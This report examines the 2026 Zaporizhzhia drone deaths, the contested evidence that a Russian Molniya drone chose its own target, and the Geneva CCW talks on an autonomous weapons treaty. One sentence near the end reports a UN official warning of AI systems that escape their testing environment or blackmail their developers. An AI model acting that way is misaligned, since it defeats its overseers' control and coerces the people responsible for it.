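# The Zaporizhzhia autonomous drone deaths and the November 2026 Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

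## What are autonomous weapons, and who makes international rules about them?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and campaigners call them "killer robots". The laws of war apply to them as to all other weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether to write one at talks in Geneva held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of weapons. The talks reached a decision point in November 2026, four months after a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators say the drone chose its own target. The November conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold reported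 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), but left open whether that instrument will be legally binding.

### Who picks the target

Suppose an army wants to use a small drone with an explosive charge to destroy a supply truck on a road behind the front line. Software can control a larger or smaller part of the attack.

A remotely piloted drone has almost no autonomy. A soldier watches the video from the drone's camera, sees a truck, decides to hit it and steers the drone into it. If the enemy jams the drone's radio link, the soldier loses the video and can no longer steer.

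A drone with lock-on software is less vulnerable to jamming. The soldier still chooses the target, finding the truck on the screen and marking it. The software then follows the marked shape and flies the last stretch alone, so jamming in the final seconds no longer saves the truck.

Software that recommends targets carries no weapon itself and runs before anyone launches a drone. For example, a program searches hours of surveillance video, flags a truck as probably military and adds it to a list. An officer then reads the list and decides whether to order a strike.

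A soldier launches an autonomous drone with a description of its targets, such as military trucks along ten kilometres of road, rather than a particular truck to hit. On-board software compares camera images with a stored profile and selects a vehicle, and the drone dives at it. Such profiles can also use heat, movement or faces, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, an article from a civil society alliance. The soldier does not know in advance which vehicle the drone will hit. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this as the central problem, because users probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. If the software mistakes a baker's van for an army truck, nobody is watching to notice the error. Such drones appeal to militaries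 because they need no radio link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, says they are expected to be used where communications are jammed.

Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on whether it chooses its own target. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

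States have come close to the same view in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where they discuss and draft texts on the subject. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. For the truck, identifying means matching the image to the profile, selecting means settling on this vehicle, and engaging means diving at it. The drafters argued over individual words, including "identify". An earlier formula, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), has only "select and engage". The chair put "identify" back in for the December draft, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

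Under the draft, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person set the parameters of the target, so a soldier who gives the instruction "military trucks on this road" has not selected the truck that is hit. Despite the label "lethal", the draft also covers weapons that do not kill anyone, such as a drone that wrecks an empty vehicle. A weapon with an off switch can still be autonomous. *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, a Reuters report by Farge on an earlier round, described fully autonomous weapons as having no human-operated "kill switch", but the December draft asks states to make sure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time, which would make no sense if the lack of a switch defined them.

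Some weapons are hard to categorize. Suppose the lock-on drone loses the truck a person marked behind some trees, and its software locks onto the next truck-like shape that appears. The software, rather than a person, has then chosen the second target. The two attacks would look identical from the ground, and telling them apart would take evidence about the software and its settings for that flight. Software that recommends targets can also be hard to categorize, because an officer who approves every item on the list within seconds is only nominally making the decision. In its draft, the expert group calls the habit behind this "automation bias" and asks states to reduce it, but a system in which a person approves the targets still falls outside the definition.

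The wording also covers weapons that armies and navies have owned for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx gun that defends warships, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and loitering munitions of the Harpy class, which circle until they find a target. Under defined conditions, each can select and engage targets without a human firing each shot.

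This partly explains why serious sources disagree on whether autonomous weapons exist yet. The ICRC wrote in June 2026 that they are "already a reality". Three months earlier, the Congressional Research Service described them as "not yet in widespread development", and in August ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed their use on the battlefield. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea fits the definition and alarms few people. The dispute is mostly about weapons that search for vehicles and people in places where civilians also live. The expert group's draft allows some types of system to be excluded later.

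### How the CCW makes law

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. It is a framework convention, which means the main treaty contains general provisions, such as how to join and how to add new rules, while separate treaties called protocols contain the bans and restrictions. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), any state party may propose a new protocol at any time, and the parties review the convention and its protocols every five years. The November 2026 conference was the seventh such review.

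A protocol binds only the states that accept it. UNODA's membership list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, showed 128 parties to the convention in March 2025 and fewer to each of its five protocols.

| Protocol | Adopted | What it does | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II (as amended) | 1980, amended 1996 | Restricts mines and booby traps; bans undetectable anti-personnel mines | 107 |
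| III | 1980 | Bans the use of incendiary weapons against civilians | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Sets duties to clear unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China and Israel belong to the convention, but Iran, North Korea, Syria and Yemen do not. A protocol on autonomous weapons would apply to a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia only if the parties adopted it and Russia then accepted it separately.

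The first hurdle is high because the CCW decides by consensus, which means a single state can stop a text by objecting. The rule covers procedure as well as substance. In 2023 the parties met for three days and failed to confirm their own rules of procedure, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023) of that meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* adds that some states have blocked observers from taking part and insisted on informal meetings, which prevented debate on the substance.

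Russia gave a recent example when the expert group opened its last session on 31 August 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript, the Russian delegate agreed to the rules of procedure on the condition that the agreement would be void if non-governmental organisations "politicised" the work or made accusations against a state party.

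The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the main military powers take part in the forum. A rule they have agreed to is more likely to change what they build than one written without them. This is a fair argument, but its strength depends on whether the forum produces rules, and so far it has produced few.

In 2001 the parties to the CCW amended the convention so that its rules would apply to civil wars. In 2003 they adopted Protocol V, the first multilateral agreement on unexploded and abandoned munitions. It covers clearance, the protection of civilians, records of what forces have fired, and help for victims. Press coverage of the talks has carried the claim that the CCW has made no new weapons law in 30 years, which is wrong if taken literally.

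A narrower version of the claim is true. The CCW last banned a type of weapon in 1995, with Protocol IV, and last tightened the limits on one in May 1996, when the parties amended the protocol on mines. Both dates are a little over 30 years before the November conference. Protocol V, which came later, deals with explosives left behind after fighting and doesn't ban or restrict any weapon.

Protocol IV is treaty supporters' favourite precedent. UNODA presents it as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it, and the ICRC cites it as proof that preventive rules work. It does show that consensus can produce a ban, but it covered a narrow class of single-purpose weapons that no army yet depended on. Autonomy, by contrast, can be added to an ordinary drone with software, and several militaries already have it in their air defences, so accepting limits on it would be a bigger concession.

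### From first talks to a deadline

The CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2014, and its expert group began discussing them in 2017. In 2018 and 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirmed the existing consensus that international humanitarian law (the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters) applies to these weapons. Countries found the question of new law harder and kept extending the talks. Farge reported from one round that they had stopped short of launching treaty negotiations and had agreed "merely to continue discussions".

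By May 2023 the group still had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Its Brazilian chair had proposed defining them as weapons that, once activated, select and apply force to targets without human intervention, and many states supported this. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement issued after the session, the group instead used the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", which is not a definition. The group's one prohibition was that states must not use such weapons if they cannot be used lawfully. The ICRC concluded that this added nothing to existing law, since it gave no guidance on which weapons those would be.

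That autumn, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called on world leaders to start negotiating a legally binding instrument and to finish by 2026. They wanted to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and machines that target people, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where they may operate, for how long and against what. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reproduces the UN's account. The 2026 date had no legal force, but it gave campaigners a way to measure progress. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, saying that "the risks have intensified" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

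The CCW's parties responded in November 2023 by giving the expert group a new mandate, the decision that sets what it must produce and by when. The group had to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. The previous mandate, from 2022, had required only "possible measures", so the group now had to draft text that could go into an agreement, such as a definition, prohibitions and duties for commanders. Reaching Critical Will complained in its *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* that civil society groups could not follow the talks that led to the new mandate.

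The last four words of the phrase leave open whether the instrument will be a treaty or something non-binding, such as a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Reuters (2026) reported that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding law because they considered existing law sufficient. Many other states wanted a treaty. Both camps could accept the mandate because it did not settle the question, but delegates then spent three years negotiating text without knowing whether it would ever bind their governments.

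The timetable also undercut the UN and Red Cross appeal from the start. The mandate asked the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and to report to the 2026 review conference. The parties would therefore receive the material for a treaty in 2026, the year by which Guterres and Spoljaric wanted the treaty done.

At the group's second session of 2024, its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised after each round as positions shifted. The group worked from it for the rest of its mandate, which allowed ten days of formal meetings a year. This process produced a provisional version of the definition that the group had failed to reach in 2023. The text also won support from states impatient for progress. At the September 2025 session, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.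 By the end of that year the number had reached 46, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) from Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions. The December draft still opened with a warning that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did.

The group adopted its final report in September 2026, and its mandate ended. In den Bosch then presented two recommendations to the states preparing the November conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another unofficial transcript. The states should consider and endorse the elements, still without prejudging the nature of the instrument, and decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. Neither recommendation mentioned negotiations. The conference therefore had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding protocol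 on autonomous weapons or continue discussions, and any one of the 128 states could block negotiations.

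## What happened in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and did a machine choose the target?

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded, killing three people. On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation in which Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic examiners said that nobody had been flying the drone and that a computer on board had picked its final target.

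There is good evidence that the drone had no pilot, but weaker evidence that its software selected a target on this flight. The claim about the software depends on code that, as far as anyone has reported, only Ukrainian experts have read, and the drone crashed before it reached whatever it was heading for. People had also chosen the petrol station before launch, so even on Ukraine's account the computer made only part of the decision.

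### The attack and its victims

Late that afternoon the State Emergency Service reported one woman dead and at least ten people injured, including a child, according to KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі*. By evening the service counted two dead, an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man. The nine injured were five women, three men and an eight-year-old boy, and five of them were in hospital, Шподарева reported in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026).

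Accounts published in August name the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Bubynets was an accounting student, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, and died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Her age differs by a year from the July reports, which may be due to an early mistake or a birthday. Karpiy was not listed among those who died on 6 July. He was presumably one of the three injured men and died later, in which case eight of the eleven casualties survived.

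The hour of the attack is uncertain. The emergency service said it happened in the morning, while prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* put it in the afternoon. Шподарева's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026), one of the earliest reports of a death, went online at 16:33, which fits an afternoon strike better. The confusion may come from an earlier attack, since 24 Канал's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (2026) reported before ten that morning that drones had hit a petrol station in the city and wounded three people.

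Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, said that day that a kamikaze drone (one that destroys itself in the attack) had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars there, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*. In the New York Times investigation's account, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the drone crashed into the wall of an apartment building in its path and exploded near people sheltering below, scattering fragments over the area.

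The two descriptions are compatible if the wall stood close to the station, but Fedorov described a hit and the later account describes a miss. The difference matters for judging whether a machine chose the target, because a miss leaves much less evidence of what the drone was aiming at.

The city was under attack almost every day that week. РБК-Україна listed a drone strike on a meat plant on 2 July, guided bombs that killed one person at a factory on 3 July, drones that killed a worker at a parcel office that evening, and strikes on 4 July that damaged a block of flats. On 17 July, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russian drone units had orders to hit petrol stations, trucks, buses and cars, as Chiu reported in *Ukrainian Intel Warns of Russian Campaign to Target Frontline Civilian Logistics* (2026). If that is correct, commanders had chosen petrol stations as targets,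 regardless of what the software on any one drone did afterwards.

### How many drones took part

Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that the drone that killed the three people had been flying in a group of about six. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, reports this in *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), its summary of the newspaper's investigation. Russia was launching these drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves. Before the officials gave their account, Fedorov had spoken of a single drone on 6 July, while the emergency service had written of drones in the plural.

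The officials said that some of the drones with AI equipment exploded during the attack and that others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Meduza does not give a number for either group or say what the others hit. "About six" is therefore the number of drones in the air, and it is unclear how many reached the petrol station.

### How the drone is said to have worked

The drone was a Molniya ("Lightning"), a mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft. ZN.ua's *Дрон із системою штучного інтелекту самостійно обрав ціль* compares it to a small model aeroplane. According to the Ukrainian experts, people controlled the first stage of the attack and software controlled the later stages.

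Before launch, operators set the drone's course to one petrol station. They also loaded pictures of the terrain, which its computer could use to stay on course. As the drone neared the station, its software searched for kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and picked one to hit. The experts think it was most likely looking for propane tanks on this flight.

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars and that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision. ZN.ua explains that developers train this kind of recognition software on thousands of pictures of things such as rivers, military trucks or people. The software learns to recognize a category rather than a particular object, so software trained to recognize tanks responds to anything in the camera's view that looks enough like one.

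The drones' builders had not encrypted the modules, so Ukrainian experts could open the terrain pictures and read the code, which specified the classes of object the software had been trained to attack. Published accounts repeat the example of propane tanks but do not give the full list, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also included vehicles or people, both usually present at a petrol station.

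Nothing in the accounts suggests that the software aimed at the three people who died. They were near a wall that the drone flew into. If the Ukrainian findings are right, nobody could turn the drone away or break off the attack after launch. A human pilot with a working video link could have done so, though a pilot might also have hit the same building.

### What the wreckage can prove about one flight

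The claim that the drone chose its own target has two parts: no person controlled it in flight, and its software selected what to hit rather than following a precise instruction someone had stored in it.

The evidence that the drones had no pilot is strong. They carried video cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence officials said that none of the half-dozen in the group was emitting radio signals. An antenna can break off in a crash, but that is less likely to explain several wrecks without antennas, some of them nearly whole. Crash damage also can't explain the radio silence, which was observed during the flight. Three days before the deaths, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) reported that drone detectors did not work against these aircraft.

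Another possible explanation is that operators steered the drones through long fibre-optic cables, as both armies do with some drones. These cables need no antenna and give off no radio signal. But the accounts of the Zaporizhzhia wrecks do not mention a cable, and investigators would probably have noticed one on a drone that had come down intact.

The missing antennas and radio silence are the best evidence in the case, but they don't establish whether a person or the drone chose the target. A drone can hit the exact spot a person picked without a pilot steering it, as cruise missiles have done for decades by flying to a stored location. The terrain pictures in the Molniya's computer are just as consistent with this, because they help a drone navigate and don't show how it selects a target.

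The Nvidia module does not show whether a machine chose the target either, because it is a general-purpose computer that can run navigation software, recognition software or both. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, and said only that the part "may" indicate that the missile uses AI, as reported in Компьютерное Обозрение's *У новій російській ракеті “монохром” виявили Nvidia Jetson*. The same caution applies to a drone if the module is the only evidence investigators have.

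The code is the most important evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, investigators found that it specified classes of objects. Software built that way has to pick among whatever matching objects come into view. If the computer had instead held a picture of one specific tank at one specific station, a person would have selected that tank and the software would only have found it again. The finding is somewhat more credible because Ukrainian soldiers had already suspected autonomy from the modules and the missing antennas, and the later examination supported their suspicion, according to ZN.ua.

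Still, the code can't establish which of its capabilities the drone used on 6 July. The drone may still have been following its course when it hit the wall, or its recognition software may have been running. The software may have already found a tank, or it may have found nothing. Damage to only a tank at the station would have been physical evidence of a choice, but damage to a wall short of the station is not. A flight log or saved camera images could show what the software had detected, but Meduza mentions neither among the findings.

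It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, places the readable software "inside the wreckage", and Meduza refers to the minicomputer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware writes of modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Code from the drone that killed the three people would be direct evidence about that aircraft, but if the code came from others in the group, investigators have to assume that all of them carried the same software. That assumption is reasonable for drones launched together, but less certain for a system that Russia was still testing and may have been changing between flights. The earlier attack on a petrol station that day is another reason to want a public record of where each wreck was found.

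The evidence makes it likely that the drone was built to select its own final target and was on its way to do so. It is not known whether it had already selected one when it crashed.

### Who has checked the findings

Ukrainians did the forensic work. The Norwegian news agency NTB reported in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) that Ukraine's military and its investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

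People outside Ukraine have confirmed a small part of this. Officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones with AI equipment, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each. The newspaper sent photographs of the hardware to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Meduza pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. None of the accounts describes a foreign laboratory, a UN body or any other outside examiner reading the code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discussed the case's significance with the newspaper, but the summaries do not mention Bondar examining the wreck.

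Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, which is a reason to want outside confirmation of the findings. There are also grounds for taking them seriously, since alarm about weapons that select their own targets could harm Ukraine too. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (not the regional governor) has acknowledged that Ukraine was testing such AI systems in occupied Crimea.

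Ukrainian specialists had described these drones before the three deaths at the petrol station. By 1 July, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio expert known as "Flash" who advised the defence minister, had reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, carrying only a camera and a computer, had attacked a Ukrainian site. He called it "a bad sign" and expected navigation, the search for targets and the attack itself to become fully autonomous, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026).

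The Russian government appears not to have responded to the investigation. The nearest thing to a Russian reaction was published on 1 July, before the strike, by Life.ru, a news site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry. Its article *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) relayed Beskrestnov's warning and praised Russian industry for making drones less vulnerable to jamming. The article shows that a state-funded outlet was happy for readers to believe in such a weapon, but it is not independent evidence that the weapon exists, because its account of the drone came from Beskrestnov.

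### What "fully autonomous" leaves out

People picked the petrol station. Many headlines omitted this and called the drone fully autonomous. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, also left it out when he told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike".

How much this matters depends on what counts as the target. If it is the station, humans selected it and the computer only chose where to hit it. Tom's Hardware leans towards this view when it writes that software selected the "final aim point". On this view, the Molniya resembles a drone with lock-on software. But no human selected the target if that means the tank, or whatever other object the software picks.

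The second view is more convincing. A soldier who uses lock-on software has at least seen the object. In Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian account is right, nobody was watching when the drone arrived, and nobody had decided whether it would dive at a tank at the edge of the forecourt or at one beside a queue of cars, even though the two attacks would have had different victims. The expert group's draft definition supports this view, because it does not count describing a target in advance as selecting it.

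"Fully" is still too strong. A hypothetical drone that searches ten kilometres of road for trucks would have far more freedom than one that operators send to a single address. The Molniya's software had only a narrow choice to make, and people decided to attack a civilian petrol station. Whether that decision was legal is a separate question.

### Where the computers came from

Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell these modules in Russia. According to The Insider, the company conceded that resellers offer them widely and said it could not track each device after the first sale. The Jetson Orin is an ordinary civilian product that a buyer in a third country can get without special connections.

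The Insider cites an earlier Reuters report in which US officials named China and Hong Kong as major transit points for restricted technology bound for Russia. It also cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Neither the route nor the estimate is specific to the Molniya, and the article does not trace the Zaporizhzhia modules to any seller.

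The missile that Ukrainian intelligence examined in August contained a Jetson Orin module whose markings date it to March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. The module therefore did not come from stocks that Russia had bought before the restrictions.

Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, used the case as an example of how hard it is to deny technology to US adversaries. Cheap modules are especially hard to deny. A government can try to track the large processors that go into data centres, but a part that costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a small drone is easy to buy in modest numbers and easy to post. The price also suggests that a shortage of computers is unlikely to stop Russia from equipping more drones this way.

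### Whether it was the first

Newspapers made the case famous as a "first", but they meant different things by it. Bondar claimed only that this was the first documented instance in which a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system had killed civilians. Ruberry reported more broadly that experts believed these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human "in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision to strike. CNN Brasil dropped the reference to Russia and wrote that this would be the first case in which AI-operated equipment had killed people.

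If the claim is that this was the first use of an autonomous weapon, it is wrong, because some air-defence guns and loitering munitions have fitted the definition for decades. Russia's self-targeting drones also predate 6 July. Ukrainian officials say that Russia had been testing autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Tom's Hardware reports months of self-targeting trials before that. Beskrestnov said that another Russian drone, the V2U, had used the same arrangement of camera and computer.

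Several reports describe the Molniya in use before the deaths. In late June, Ukrainian units on the Zaporizhzhia front used interceptor drones to shoot down Molniyas with "artificial intelligence elements", according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). That phrase could mean anything from help with navigation to full target selection. On 3 July, Beskrestnov warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, as Костенко reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026).

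It is harder to say whether these were the first such deaths anywhere, mainly because of an earlier case in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, against retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

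The panel's report described what the Kargu-2 could do and said it was present on the battlefield, but did not establish that one had selected a target by itself, or that anyone had died in such an attack. Some newspapers nevertheless took the report to mean that a machine had already hunted down and killed people on its own. The manufacturer, STM, said afterwards that an operator has to authorise an attack.

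The Libyan report and the Zaporizhzhia investigation share a weakness: both infer what happened in an attack partly from what the weapon could do. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better in most other respects. Investigators there have computers they can read, air-defence observations of the flight, and three named victims of a particular explosion. The Libyan case has none of these, although it may have involved an earlier, undocumented death.

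The deaths at the petrol station are the first civilian deaths for which Ukraine has published a case of this kind against a Russian drone, but earlier ones may have gone unrecognised, including in Zaporizhzhia. According to ZN.ua, the forensic experts also examined debris from other deadly strikes on the city and found Nvidia minicomputers in wrecks from more than one attack. Drones killed the worker at the parcel office on the evening of 3 July, the day Beskrestnov warned about large-scale use. Nobody has said that those drones were autonomous, and they may well have had pilots. But an explosion can destroy the parts that would show how a drone found its target, and investigators do not recover every computer.

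## How were the deaths invoked before the Geneva conference?

Between 24 August and the opening of the conference on 16 November 2026, journalists, commentators and one senior UN official cited the Zaporizhzhia deaths in the argument over autonomous weapons. The official, High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk, called for a ban. António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric did not mention the case, although they renewed their appeal for a treaty a day after the story broke. The deaths appear far more often in the press than in diplomats' reported remarks. Short retellings tended to leave out that people had chosen the petrol station and that the drone crashed before it reached a target. None of the coverage reports that the deaths changed a government's position.

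### What treaty supporters cited before August

In July the press attributed the three deaths to an ordinary drone strike, so nobody could cite them in a debate about autonomy until The New York Times published its investigation.

Treaty supporters already had other examples. On 15 June, Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that the UN had warned for years about lethal autonomous weapons and that "this reality is now upon us". According to the German broadcaster DW, he pointed to drones in Ukraine, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Sudan, Myanmar and the Middle East. An AFP report on the speech, Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*, adds that his office had documented more than 1,000 civilians killed by drone strikes in Sudan between January and May. That count includes all drone strikes, and a person may well have chosen the target in every one.

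New Scientist reported in June that a Ukrainian drone maker had described a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarised the story with the caveat "if true". It described the mission as a one-off and noted that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

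By 17 August, Small Wars Journal (2026) was citing a Ukrainian test as a sign of "how far diplomacy has fallen behind technology". The Zaporizhzhia story came out a week later and provided another example for this argument, in which a drone launched by Russia had killed civilians.

### The first retellings

The New York Times connected the deaths to the policy dispute from the start. The Uruguayan newspaper El País ran the investigation in Spanish as *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). The summary under its headline said that the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that work without human involvement, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer.

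Other outlets condensed the story within a day, and their headlines differed in how much certainty they conveyed.

| Source | Date | How the headline describes the drone | Whom the headline credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruberry | 24 August | "Fully autonomous" | Nobody |
| Meduza | 24 August | "Fully autonomous" and run by a minicomputer | The New York Times |
| CNN Brasil | 24 August | Guided by AI | A newspaper |
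| Katola | 25 August | "Chose its own target" | Nobody |
| The Insider | 25 August | Experimental and AI-controlled | Ukraine and The New York Times |
| El País | 25 August | Guided completely by AI | Nobody |

Only one of the six headlines attributes the finding to Ukraine, a party to the war. None mentions that people had sent the drone to the petrol station. Katola's headline, in which the drone "chose its own target and killed three", could also lead readers to assume that the three people were the target.

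The articles were more careful than their headlines. CNN Brasil cited officials in Kyiv and reported that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. The Insider attributed the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the specialists who had examined the wreckage. The articles included most of the caveats, but did not address whether the software had selected anything by the time of the crash.

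### The UN and Red Cross appeal of 25 August

Guterres and Spoljaric issued their joint statement barely a day after the New York Times story. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", namely "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They named no incident, weapon or country in the text, which the ICRC published in full. Their closest reference was a general remark that advanced technologies on the battlefield were increasing the danger to civilians.

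They argued that the matter was urgent because the technology was developing quickly and the scientists and engineers who build these systems "have themselves raised the alarm". They asked states to use the November conference, "the clearest path available", to start negotiating a legally binding instrument.

The main news agency reports of the Geneva briefing do not mention the case either. UN spokesperson Alessandra Vellucci read out the statement, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office told reporters that the decision to take a life must always stay with a human being, according to a Reuters story in The Irish Times. Reuters listed Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf as places where armies had used "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons", but wrote that fully autonomous ones were "not known to have been used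 against human targets".

One newspaper article available on 25 August reported that an autonomous drone had killed three people, while another said that such weapons "could soon be used in conflicts".

The joint statement is consistent with the investigation. Guterres and Spoljaric drew the line at machines that target humans. If the Ukrainian experts are right that the drone was looking for propane tanks, the autonomous weapon did not cross that line in Zaporizhzhia, because it killed people without targeting them.

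The same distinction makes Reuters' sentence about human targets defensible, at least in this case. The Bakhmut test is stronger evidence against it, because drones ordered to destroy everything would have treated soldiers as targets. But the only evidence for that account was the manufacturer's word, so Reuters could reasonably decline to call it known.

The Associated Press's coverage is harder to reconcile with the investigation. It correctly reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use in battle, but wrote that civilians needed protection "for when that day may come". This implies that no such use had occurred, although Ukrainian investigators had just announced one.

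The statement probably omits the deaths because it was finished before the newspaper reported them, as the heads of two organisations needed time to agree on the text. The two leaders might have left the deaths out even with more time. The Red Cross works on both sides of wars and guards its neutrality, and they were asking for a decision that Russia could block. Attributing a strike to Russia on Ukrainian evidence would have made Russia's agreement less likely.

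### The UN's human rights chief cites the case

Opening a session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk said he was "horrified by reports that fully autonomous drones" launched by Russia had killed three Ukrainians "last month", according to the transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC63* (2026). He added that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too, and joined calls for "the urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement".

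Some details in the speech were wrong. The strike took place in July, and only the news of it came out the month before the speech. He spoke of several drones, whereas the investigators attributed the deaths to one. But he presented the story as "reports", and the UN's own news article, republished as Global Issues' *AI* (2026), was more cautious still, writing that Russia had "allegedly" deployed the drones.

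OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is less cautious. Its computer-generated summary of the speech still refers to reports, but the explanation below it describes autonomous drones "which have killed civilians" and classes the event as direct harm. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher counting incidents in the database would find the case recorded as settled. The summary also attributes urgent calls for a ban to the incident, although campaigners had been making such calls for years.

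Türk mentioned the deaths in one sentence of a half-hour speech, in a passage about the war in Ukraine. Much later in the speech, he warned of AI systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail their developers, but he did not mention the drones again. The UN's news article took its headline from the later passage, on AI as an "existential risk to humanity".

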